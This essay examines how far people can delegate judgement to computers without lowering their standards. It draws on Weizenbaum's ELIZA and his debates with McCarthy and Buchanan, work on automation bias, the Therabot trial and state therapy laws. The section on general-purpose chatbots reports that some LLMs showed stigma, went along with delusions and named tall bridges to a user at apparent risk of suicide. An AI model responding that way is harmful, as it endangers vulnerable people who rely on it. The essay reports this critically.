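# How much responsibility can people hand over to computers without losing their own standards?

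## What it means to hand a judgement to a computer

Delegating a judgement to a computer means acting on its output instead of one's own judgement, with little or no independent checking. People and institutions have done this since the 1960s, at first with programs for narrow tasks and now with systems that write, recommend and decide across many kinds of work. Critics have warned for nearly as long that those who delegate stop holding the work to their earlier standard. A standard here is the level of quality, proof, skill or honesty that a person or institution requires before accepting a piece of work or a decision.

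Suppose a manager has to give her board an analysis of a new market. She asks for a draft from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text to write, summarise, answer questions and produce code. The draft arrives within a minute. She finds it fluent, changes two words, signs it and sends it to the board, which commits money based on it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes nearly this case, in which a manager approves an elegant market analysis without knowing which assumptions make it plausible. The analysis may be sound, but if a board member asks why it assumes growth of eight per cent rather than four, she can't explain, although she could have when she produced such figures herself.

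If a manager asks a model for a list of competitors and then looks each of them up, few people would say that she has delegated anything. The definition of "AI delegation" in *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) roughly agrees. Under that definition, a person delegates when they carry an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing into a decision of some consequence with little verification, little comparison with alternatives, or less deliberation. Any one of these is enough. Someone who gets drafts from three models and picks the best has compared alternatives, but still delegates if they check none of the drafts. Asking the model whether its own figures are right does not count as verification, because verification means testing an output against evidence that does not come from the same computer.

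Other writers define delegation differently. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out whole tasks for a user, defines it as the "transfer of task execution authority to a system". By that definition, the manager delegates as soon as she lets the model write, however carefully she checks the result. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also count the assignment of responsibility and authority as part of delegating, with accountability for the outcome following from it. That definition is sensible for designing a system but less useful for studying what people do, because it is often disputed whether any responsibility moves with the work.

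No one knows how many people delegate in the strong sense. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies so far measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe anyone relying on an AI system in a decision that matters. They suggest testing whether people adopt a recommendation that contradicts their own prior view or an expert's, whether they search less before deciding, and whether they can still justify the decision in their own words, which the manager could not do.

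### What the manager can hand over

A person might hand over to a computer the writing of an analysis, the judgement of whether it is good enough to send, or the decision about what makes an analysis good. These have quite different consequences, but people tend not to distinguish between them.

Yao distinguishes doing a task from setting its goals, and grants for the sake of argument that an AI system could execute every task flawlessly once somebody had specified the goal and the constraints. Somebody would still have to decide which goals are worth pursuing, whose interests count and who answers for the result. For example, if a city asked such a system to optimise its traffic, people would still have to decide how to weigh the conflicting goals of fast journeys, pedestrian safety and low emissions, even if the system could forecast each perfectly.

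Judging the result falls between doing the task and setting its goal, and how hard it is depends on the task. The philosopher Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished clear standards from fuzzy ones. Under a clear standard, anyone can classify each decision as correct or incorrect. A bettor's horse either wins or loses, for example, so if he routinely picks winners, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Under a fuzzy standard, such as the one a professor uses for grading, nobody can count the "correct" decisions, so one has to look at the reasons given for each. Moor's example of a computer working under a fuzzy standard was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It applied more than 200 rules and could show a doctor which of them had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its treatment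 recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, and experts disagreed among themselves about some of the answers.

The market analysis falls under a fuzzy standard. The board may not learn for years whether it was right, and until then the reasons behind it are nearly all the evidence of its quality. The manager discards that evidence when she approves the analysis without the reasons. She could ask the LLM for a page of them, but Yao argues that an explanation helps only where people test it, and that a generated explanation nobody questions is just for show.

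Tomašev and colleagues make a related distinction between tasks by how much work it takes to check the result. Software can check a mathematical proof with little effort, so it matters little who or what produced it, whereas open-ended research needs either a delegate one has good reason to trust or labour-intensive oversight. They also ask whether anyone can undo the result. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one, which is a reason to check it just before it is sent.

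Moor thought the one thing computers should never do is decide people's basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, because there are no further goals by which anyone could assess such a decision. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, discusses a similar principle that humans should choose how and whether to delegate, and should do so for objectives that humans have chosen. A later paper, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, disputes that such a line can hold, because values are intertwined with computer decision making throughout. That description seems right. If the model's draft has a long section on revenue and none on how the expansion would affect existing staff, it reflects a ranking of some values above others, and the manager who signs it has accepted that ranking, probably without noticing. The objection therefore gives her one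 more thing to check, but it doesn't justify ceasing to care who does the ranking.

### What she still owes

"Responsibility" can mean several things in these arguments. The 2011 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes them using the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated four senses: having duties that come with a role, causing an outcome, being legally liable for harm, and having the capacity to understand and follow norms. An LLM can cause an outcome, but it has no role duties that it could feel bound by, and nobody can sue it.

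Three meanings of "responsibility" matter for the manager. Her job gives her a duty to make sure the analysis is sound, and a duty to answer to the board if it isn't. In the cases that follow, responsibility means both duties. Accountability enforces the second by requiring a named person or body to explain a decision to others and bear the consequences. Legal liability is separate. If investors lose money, a court might order the company to pay and leave the manager alone, or find that nobody broke the law, and the board could still want to know why she signed. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommends keeping accountability separate from liability to pay compensation, because once the only question is who pays, people lose interest in what everyone involved did.

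An often-quoted page from a 1979 internal IBM training states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, relays an account that someone found the page among their father's work documents and that a flood later destroyed it. IBM's archivists could not locate a copy. The page is therefore weak evidence of what IBM as a company believed, but its argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, and people still argue about it.

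The 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three conditions that most accounts share for holding a person responsible: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. The manager meets all three. She could have read the draft properly, she knew that such systems make mistakes, and nobody forced her to sign. Responsibility is harder to assign when one firm builds a system, another buys it, and a clerk with no say in either choice uses it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Some go further and describe a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm because nobody could predict or control the machine.

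### How a standard falls

People lose their standards most quickly when they stop checking the computer's work. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and to miss or discount evidence against it, and they have measured it in experiments with pilots, recruiters and others. The usual remedy is human oversight, in which a person can check, correct or stop the system. But Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that an overseer can become a rubber stamp, and that oversight depends on whether the person has the time, information, incentives and attention to contest the output. The amount of output can be enough to make that impossible. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term span of control from the study of organisations, where it refers to how many workers one manager can manage effectively, and ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee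 without exhaustion and with few errors. A manager who signs one generated report a week may read it, but if she signs forty a day, her signature is weaker evidence that she has read them.

A manager who has stopped checking a computer's work can start again, unless she has lost the ability to check. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task, and it is often harmless. Yao observes that most people no longer navigate by the stars or calculate with logarithm tables, and are none the worse for it. The loss matters where somebody still needs the skill to notice a mistake. A doctor who no longer works out a figure by hand, for example, still needs to see when it is clinically implausible. In *Computers in control* (1999), Kuflik warned that relying on a program magnifies human fallibility if its users lose touch with the human experience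 that its designers drew on. The manager's successors, who have never built a market analysis, are worse placed to check the computer's work than she is.

Standards can also fall without anybody becoming careless or unskilled, because people come to call whatever the machine produces good. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* warns that people's moral sense of what is "right" may shrink to the "correct" result of a calculation. For example, after a year of generated reports, a board might get used to twelve smooth pages with a table on each and send back a rough six-page memo from the one analyst who telephoned some customers. The people involved find this decline hard to detect because the work has improved by the new measure. Yao describes a similar decline in institutions that still treat a polished document as proof of understanding when it is no longer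 evidence of any.

An institution can also keep a written standard while nobody remains who must answer for it. The philosopher Trystan Goetze, in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), compares two ways of refusing a loan. An applicant refused by a human adviser can ask for the reasons, call them biased, and complain to a supervisor or a regulator, while an applicant refused by a computer may get no reasons and may not know whom to petition. Goetze stresses that this is true however accurate the computer is. The change may also affect people inside the institution. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns of a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that an interface can put between its users and the harm they do. Few institutions choose such an outcome. In Yao's account, it builds up from local decisions that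 are each defensible, as when an overwhelmed public office automates the sorting of its cases and nobody asks who will still practise the judgement.

### The case for delegating

None of this shows that delegation is a mistake, and the case for it is strong. People have long depended on pilots, translators, engineers and judges whose work they cannot check, and a society in which everyone verified everything would get little done. Before the manager used an LLM, she may well have signed analyses that a junior colleague wrote and she only skimmed. If so, she did not abandon careful personal scrutiny by using the LLM, because it was never her standard.

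Human judgement is also flawed. The loan adviser in Goetze's example may be prejudiced, or may forget to mention an offer for students. Goetze rightly replies that computer systems often learn the same prejudices from records of past human decisions, but a biased system may be easier to repair than a biased profession. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, imagines a company that finds a few of its 20 million employees giving people terrible advice and replaces all 20 million to bring the rate down to zero. No one would expect this of a human workforce, but Masley claims that people do expect it of computers, and that they hold computers to far higher standards, monitor them more closely and correct them more invasively than they could any person. Computers can't be punished socially, but the only purpose of such punishment is to improve decisions.

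Much depends on whether that last step is right. If answering for a decision is valuable only because it improves the next decision, it isn't needed when a machine is well monitored. But if a refused applicant is owed an explanation for its own sake, no error rate is low enough to replace one. Masley's argument also assumes that somebody monitors the machine and has to act on what they find, so it doesn't justify an institution that buys a system without doing this.

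Moor had made the moral case for delegating long before, partly in answer to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who held that some judgements should never go to a machine. Moor considered three tempting rules and rejected them all. The first was that people should keep every decision they want to make, which he rejected for cases where a computer's diagnoses would save many lives. The second was that people should keep every decision they make better than a computer, which he rejected for work so dangerous or dull that it would be better to give it to a slightly worse machine. The third was that people should at least keep the power to override the computer. Against this, he imagined computer-driven cars that greatly reduce road deaths, with an accident rate that soars whenever a human takes the wheel, and in that case the moral argument favours removing the override.

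He allowed people to let a computer decide only if they keep asking what its competence is, how it has been demonstrated, and why it is better than a person in the particular situation. He gave the example of a company that announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which fifth of the staff has the least seniority. He expected economic pressure to discourage people from asking such questions. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* sets a higher bar for high-stakes decisions, where, with some exceptions, people should use such a tool only if it is significantly better than a human at the task. That makes sense if one expects supervisors to grow complacent, because the tool then has to be good enough to work without supervision.

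Kuflik's position seems the most workable of these. A reasonable person may defer to greater expertise, human or computer, but can't give up what Kuflik calls "background-oversight" responsibility. This is the duty to review from time to time whether the expert is still doing what people authorised it to do, and to withdraw the authority if it isn't. The manager doesn't need to rebuild every figure, but somebody at her company has to compare the model's past analyses with what the markets then did, and have the power to stop using the model. This duty falls mainly on the delegating institution, the organisation that decides to use a computer for a judgement its own people used to make, because a single employee can rarely arrange such a review alone.

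Whether a particular delegation lowered a standard is a factual question. Answering it requires knowing what the institution handed over (the task, the judging or the standard itself), what standard its people kept before, what happened to that standard afterwards, who answered for the result, and what oversight the institution owed. The earlier standard needs the most care. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno insist that any verdict on AI advice is a comparison, and should state its baseline and who ended up better or worse off. For someone who could never afford a lawyer, for example, the baseline is no legal advice.

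## ELIZA and Weizenbaum's case against automated judgement

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might lose control of their machines simply by being slower than them. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* disputed the idea that a machine can do only what its makers intended. Programs that learned from experience could already beat their programmers at draughts. A program doing more serious work might finish acting before anyone had the information to stop it, so Wiener thought its users should be very sure they had given it the purpose they wanted.

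Wiener's worry largely disappears if the machine is slow enough. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist to whom Moor was partly responding in 1979, objected to some uses of computers even when the machine was slow, accurate and easy to switch off. He came to this view after watching people use a program he had written.

### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA, which Weizenbaum described in a 1966 paper, held typed conversations in English. The program did little more than take sentences apart and put them back together, and a separate script supplied its subject matter. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum's explanation that he chose a psychiatric interview because it is one of the few conversations in which one party can pose as knowing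 almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats.

The program scanned each sentence from left to right and looked up every word in a dictionary of keywords. Each keyword had two kinds of rules. A decomposition rule split the sentence into pieces around the keyword, and a reassembly rule built a reply from fixed words and some of those pieces.

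In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program drops "Well", because it comes before a comma and contains no keyword, and then finds the keyword "my". It changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you". A decomposition rule then splits the result into whatever comes before "your" (here nothing), "your" itself, and whatever follows it (here "boyfriend made you come here"). A reassembly rule prints "your" and the last piece, giving the reply "Your boyfriend made you come here", which a patient could easily hear as an invitation to go on. The next time a sentence fits the same pattern, the program uses a different reassembly rule, such as one that puts "Why do you say" in front, so that it doesn't repeat itself too obviously.

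Weizenbaum ranked the keywords because many sentences contain several. If a user typed "I think everybody hates me", the program could respond to "I" or to "everybody". He ranked "everybody" higher because people who talk about everybody usually have somebody specific in mind. The program would then ask who in particular the user was thinking of.

When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA replied with a stock phrase like "Please go on" or with something from earlier in the conversation. Near the end of the published exchange, the user types only "Bullies". The program has no rule for that word, so it retrieves her earlier remark about her boyfriend, which it had stored because it contained "my", and produces a question about whether "that" has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had no information about what "bullies" or "boyfriend" means. The user connected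 the two herself, although the question looks like a therapist's insight.

### What users and psychiatrists made of it

Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording people's conversations with it, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He later wrote that even very brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Others came to call this the ELIZA effect, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined in 1995 as the tendency to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols that a computer puts together.

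This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Weizenbaum reported what he saw around his laboratory but did not count how many users believed that the program understood them. The secretary's wish for privacy also doesn't show that she was deluded. DOCTOR printed its conversations on paper, and Berry quotes the scholar Nick Montfort, who compares such a record to a diary. People want to be alone with a diary without believing that it understands them.

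The reaction of some psychiatrists troubled Weizenbaum more. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford who had written a similar program, proposed with two colleagues in 1966 that computers could deliver therapy in hospitals short of therapists. They estimated that one system could handle several hundred patients an hour. The human therapist would help design and run it, and would become more efficient because he no longer had to see patients one at a time. They also described a human therapist as an information processor and decision maker who follows a set of rules. This made the proposal look much less radical, because on that view a computer with enough rules could do the same work.

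Weizenbaum thought this was cheating, according to his friend Fuchs-Kittowski's *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* (2023). A therapist has to understand the person's particular situation, and ELIZA was designed to work without that understanding. Weizenbaum was surely right about ELIZA. It is harder to say whether he was right about every possible successor, a question he spent much of his 1976 book on.

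### The argument of *Computer Power and Human Reason*

Weizenbaum began by distinguishing calculation from judgement, which later readers often describe as the difference between deciding and choosing. A computer decides by applying logic to its inputs. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum refuses to call this judgement, because it is a calculation "which could have only one outcome". A person who chooses draws on what she cares about and can be asked to stand by the result. For example, a program might work out which of two patients is more likely to survive an operation, but it takes a choice to say that this patient should get it rather than the younger one or the one who has waited longer.

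Weizenbaum argued that a computer's intelligence would always be alien with respect to a certain range of human affairs, because people get their knowledge by living a human life and a computer would have to get it some other way. He did not claim that computers would always be less intelligent than people. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), he points to a page of his book where he says he can see no way to bound the intelligence a computer might reach.

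Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may be correct. He still thought people ought not to give them such tasks, because the computer reaches its answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He compared this process to flipping a coin in a very sophisticated way.

The comparison has some force. Suppose a judge tosses a coin to choose between two sentences, and it lands on the one a careful judge would have passed. The defendant got the right sentence and still has a legitimate complaint. But suppose instead that a device matches the decisions of careful judges in 95 cases out of 100. A coin would not match them so often, so the device must be responding to at least some of what they respond to. Weizenbaum would say that the complaint remains, while a critic would say that it now covers only the five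 cases, plus whatever explanation the defendant is owed.

From this Weizenbaum concluded that the limits on what computers should do are ethical rather than technical, and that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" is odd, because a few lines earlier he had said that the bases of a computer's decisions are "always and necessarily" unacceptable. He seems to have wanted both a warning about the state of the technology and a permanent ban.

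He also argued that delegation makes responsibility disappear. In a 1972 article quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, which leaves people no basis for challenging it. His book applies this argument to managers, doctors and officials. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) summarises his claim that programs are often too complex for anyone to understand the basis for their decisions, and that the people who use them do not feel responsible for the consequences. As one example, Weizenbaum wrote that officers in the Vietnam war who had no idea what went on inside their computers effectively let them select which hamlets to bomb.

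The 1972 sentence conflates feeling no responsibility with having none. An officer who bombs a village because of a printout may feel like a messenger, but he gave the order, and somebody above him approved the use of the printout. Weizenbaum didn't think computers were the only cause. He accused doctors of becoming mere conduits between their patients and the drug companies, and software had played no part in that. He also argued that people can understand even a huge system if it is a model of a robust theory. So this part of his case is mostly about how institutions build and use computers, which they could change.

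Weizenbaum opposed automated therapy even if it "cured" people, pointing out that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders but also does harm. In his response to McCarthy, he wrote that surgeons have to distance themselves somewhat from patients psychologically in order to cut, and that many end up seeing everybody, including themselves, as objects. He feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to see themselves that way too.

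### The replies

John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and led Stanford's AI laboratory, answered with a hostile review called *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). He agreed that computers should not do things that nobody should do, but he thought therapy was something people should do, and he suspected that Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapy had little to do with how well it would work. He compared this objection to the religious objections to dissecting the human body, which faded when people found they could study the body as a machine and still respect the person.

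The two men then argued by email. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) denied that lobotomy cures anyone, assuming that it really does destroy essential parts of the personality. This answer is better than it may look, because if damage to a patient's view of herself counts as harm, a proper evaluation of a therapy program should look for that damage, and there is no need to oppose the program before anyone has looked. McCarthy asked whether it is immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, assuming the usual medical precautions for testing efficacy and side-effects. He admitted that he knew of no such program he would support, and thought that work on one was premature until people understood mental processes better.

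McCarthy thought Weizenbaum was wrong to blame rationality. If the Defense Department puts false assumptions into a program and gets false answers, the fault lies with the assumptions. That's true, and the people who chose them are responsible. But this is less helpful to someone who is affected by the answers and can't find out what the assumptions were.

He rejected the claim about alien intelligence by pointing to people who are both deaf and blind. Their experience differs enormously from other people's, yet they develop a surprisingly similar view of the world. The example isn't enough to refute the claim, because deaf-blind people still have human bodies, grow up among other people and know that they will die. Today's LLMs make the question harder to settle, because they haven't lived a human life but have learned from a vast record of what people have written about theirs.

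McCarthy also complained that Weizenbaum often accompanied his assertions with counter-assertions. The shift between "now" and "always" is a fair example. Sarasin (2022), rereading the whole book nearly half a century later, also found its argument sweeping and contradictory.

Buchanan's review was more patient. He was a computer scientist at Stanford who worked on MYCIN, the medical program that Moor later discussed, so he had an interest in the outcome. He wrote the review for *The Pharos*, a medical society's magazine. Stanford issued it in November 1976 as an Artificial Intelligence Laboratory technical report, together with McCarthy's review and one by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan in an email that September that the review was too deep to answer without considerable thought, which he had no time for.

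Buchanan reduced the book to an informal argument:

- **P1.** It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than "whole persons".
- **P2.** Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
- **P3.** Therefore it is wrong to have computers perform tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

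Buchanan doubted that anyone could apply P1 as it stands. People want a voting system, for example, to treat them as anonymous entities. Taken to an extreme, the argument also implies that the worst human decision maker is better qualified than the best program could ever be. He found it more credible that programs are dangerous in the hands of poor managers. He used Weizenbaum's own complaints to form a test for a good manager, who must understand the basis for a program's decisions and be able and willing to override the program. He wanted programs to help managers do this by showing how they reached a solution and answering questions about their assumptions.

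His alternative to a ban came from Wiener, who advised people in 1964 to give to man the things that are man's and to the computer the things that are the computer's. This advice doesn't specify which things belong to each, however wise it sounds.

Moor's rule is that people should choose the basic goals and values, and judge a computer's competence at everything else by the evidence. If a program sentenced offenders more consistently and with better justification than human judges, its lack of wisdom would be a strange reason to reject it. Weizenbaum also wanted people to choose the goals, but he wanted to reserve whole occupations for them too, including therapy and judging. Moor would let a computer do either job if the evidence showed it was competent, as long as people still decided what therapy and punishment are for.

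### Which premises survive a machine that performs well

Suppose somebody builds a therapy program that relieves depression as often as good therapists do and harms patients no more often. Its success would count against some of Weizenbaum's premises much more than others.

P2 is weak. A program that helps people may not fully understand them, but neither do therapists. Weizenbaum himself said flatly in his second paper on ELIZA, in 1967, that absolute understanding is impossible even between humans. Akito (2019), in *論文:コンピュータによるコンテキストの理解*, which introduces a Japanese translation of the paper, picks this out as its most striking point. If a lack of full understanding disqualified the computer, it would disqualify everybody. Perhaps computers understand much less than therapists do, and perhaps that matters a great deal, but if so, it should show up in how the patients get on.

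Weizenbaum's claim about unacceptable bases is partly right. Sentencing falls under what Moor called a fuzzy standard, so a judge who can't see a program's reasons has grounds for refusing its advice, however good its record in cases that could be scored. Those grounds would be much weaker if the program met Buchanan's demands and its reasons held up when people tested them.

The claim about responsibility still holds almost entirely, and good performance may even strengthen it. A doctor who has seen a program give 500 sound recommendations has less reason to examine the next one closely, and less practice in doing so. But this is a reason to set conditions on delegation, such as a named doctor who answers for the decision and the periodic review Kuflik asked for, rather than to ban it.

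The claim about self-image also survives, in the sense that no cure rate could refute it. Weizenbaum believed that therapy by computer would spread an idea of what a human being is, and that the harm to human culture would be too great to accept. He gave no evidence for this beyond the analogy with surgeons. In a conversation recorded some time after 1998, which appears in Pörksen's *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he says that people shouldn't measure human dignity by what a machine can or can't do, and that there is little point in debating technical feasibility with enthusiasts. This is good advice for anyone whose argument depends on what machines can't do, since a new program could refute it. It also means that a program's success can't count against Weizenbaum. Researchers could still test his prediction by asking patients how they see themselves before and after treatment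 by a computer, and comparing their answers with those of patients treated by a person.

### Lowered standards and injured dignity

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and writer known for his early work on virtual reality, took up a related worry in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010). He claimed that people "degrade themselves in order to make machines seem smart all the time". His examples include bankers who trusted algorithms to calculate credit risk before making bad loans, and teachers who teach to standardised tests so that an algorithm will rate their students highly. He made the same argument about Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a person talking to it can't tell it from a human. A pass might mean that the machine has become cleverer or that the person now expects less of a conversation.

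ELIZA fits this description well. The user who saw a point in the question about her boyfriend had supplied that point herself. Colby's account of the therapist fits too, because if therapy is mostly following rules, a program is already close to being a therapist without any improvement.

Lanier's evidence consists of examples, though, and his claim is hard to test, because people who have lowered their standards will sincerely report that the machine meets them. Testing it would require a standard that someone wrote down before people began using the machine. People also revise their standards for good reasons. Many once thought that playing chess well required deep human insight, and they changed their minds when computers beat the best players. They seem to have learned something about chess rather than degraded themselves.

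More recently, Susienka (2026) has argued in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that outsourcing certain decisions to an AI system would risk degrading people's dignity even if the system always reached the same conclusions as human experts. Her argument concerns high-stakes decisions where somebody already owes a duty to the person affected, as a doctor does to a patient or a judge to a defendant.

The person affected loses what philosophers, following Stephen Darwall, call recognition respect, which people are owed simply as human moral agents. Susienka thinks that someone sentenced to life in prison deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for his particular life and endorses it as her own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge who reads out a computer's conclusion does not bear it, even if the conclusion is right. This problem differs from a responsibility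 gap, because nothing has gone wrong with the result and everyone knows who the judge is.

Susienka argues that people who hand over hard judgements also lose some of their own capacity for them (a form of moral deskilling), along with their sense that the rules are theirs to change. A judge who has to sentence people in person must regularly consider whether the law is too harsh, a question that never comes up when a system predicts what the law requires.

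Susienka doubts that the obvious compromise, having the output reviewed by a human who can override it, is enough. Reviewers are under pressure to agree with the system, and frequent overriding would use up the time the system was meant to save. She cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, which the public should deliberate about.

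Susienka's argument is clearer than Weizenbaum's about who is injured and how, and it doesn't depend on a prediction about culture. But part of it is too broad. She objects that an AI system judges people by statistics about others like them, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". The same objection would apply to doctors, who use such statistics constantly, and a patient whose doctor ignored them would have a grievance. Her comparison with human decision makers also needs more care, because a judge with sixty cases to hear before lunch may give none of the defendants the attention she describes, and so very little recognition.

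The hardest difficulty is that Susienka doesn't say how much accuracy her right to a human decision is worth. If a hospital's computer made fewer fatal mistakes than its doctors, most patients would presumably give up some recognition in order to live. A doctor can avoid some of this conflict by checking the program's advice, deciding whether she agrees, and explaining the decision to the patient in person as her own. That would satisfy a good deal of what Susienka asks for, but it takes time, which is usually what the hospital was trying to save.

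### Automated therapy since 2025

The communication scholar Sandvig's *What I'm Reading This Week* (2015) described Weizenbaum's book as a contribution to a debate that had passed, citing its serious discussion of whether computers would serve as psychotherapists. The debate had returned by 2018, when, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, online therapy was thriving and a Stanford project called Woebot combined conversations with a computer and sessions with human therapists for people who couldn't afford the usual cost of therapy.

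In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot built on an LLM. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 access to their chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, depression scores fell by about 6.1 points on average for those with the chatbot and 2.6 points for those on the waiting list. Anxiety and concerns about eating also improved more among those with the chatbot. Users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

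This is close to the test that McCarthy asked for in 1976, and the program did well on efficacy. But the trial compared Therabot with waiting, so it doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations, and stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and a company that sold it without supervision would be selling an untested product.

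Patients' high ratings of their bond with Therabot can support either side. An advocate of the program will say that patients felt helped and understood, while Weizenbaum would have seen the same attachment his secretary formed to ELIZA. The trial was not designed to find out whether four weeks with Therabot changed how people thought of themselves, so it neither supports nor refutes his central prediction.

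General-purpose chatbots, which far more people use, have a worse record. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Jared Moore, Nick Haber and colleagues tested several LLMs against therapists' own guidelines. The models showed stigma towards people with conditions such as schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, and sometimes went along with delusions. In one test, a user said he had just lost his job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, and some of the models named bridges. A therapist would be expected to recognise that he might be considering suicide.

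In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with the patient's consent, for some supporting tasks such as preparing notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier. Utah instead allows mental-health chatbots if the supplier tells users that they are talking to a machine and protects their data.

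The Illinois law makes no exception for a program that works, and in that respect it follows Weizenbaum rather than McCarthy or Moor. The state's stated aims, however, were to protect patients from unqualified products and to protect therapists' jobs. At the federal level, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration met in November 2025 to discuss a question closer to McCarthy's, namely what evidence the agency should require from makers of therapy devices that use generative AI. The agency had not yet authorised any such device.

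Much of the disagreement depends on what care patients would otherwise get. Colby started from a shortage of therapists, as do most defenders of therapy chatbots today. For somebody on a long waiting list, Therabot monitored by a clinician is probably much better than nothing. Weizenbaum answered this kind of argument when discussing schools in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, an interview with ben-Aaron (1985). He said that even if computers raised children's reading scores, one would still have to ask why the children couldn't read, and the answer might be that they came to school hungry. A computer lets an institution feel that it is doing something while it leaves the cause alone. He had seen this at the Bank of America, where the system he helped to design allowed the bank to handle a huge number of cheques without changing how it was organised.

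It's a good question to put to a health service that buys a chatbot instead of training therapists. It is less useful to a patient, who can't train a therapist and may have to wait months to see one. If the law bars her from using a supervised program, she may well turn to a general-purpose chatbot that no clinician monitors and that its maker avoids calling therapy.

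## Pilots and recruiters who stopped checking the machine

The staff who monitored Therabot stepped in 28 times during the trial, which was probably often enough to keep them alert. Monitoring a machine that almost never fails is harder. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), taking most of her examples from industrial plants and aircraft.

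Engineers often automate a process because they think its human operator is unreliable. They then leave the same operator with whatever they couldn't automate, and expect him to watch the rest and take over if it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that he gets little practice this way, and takes over only when something has gone wrong and he needs more skill than usual. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a year watching the controls may handle them like a beginner.

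An operator who has to take over suddenly also lacks information. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but he has to act before he can do this.

Watching an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Psychologists already knew from experiments that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, then checking its decisions as it makes them is what Bainbridge called "an impossible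 task". The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

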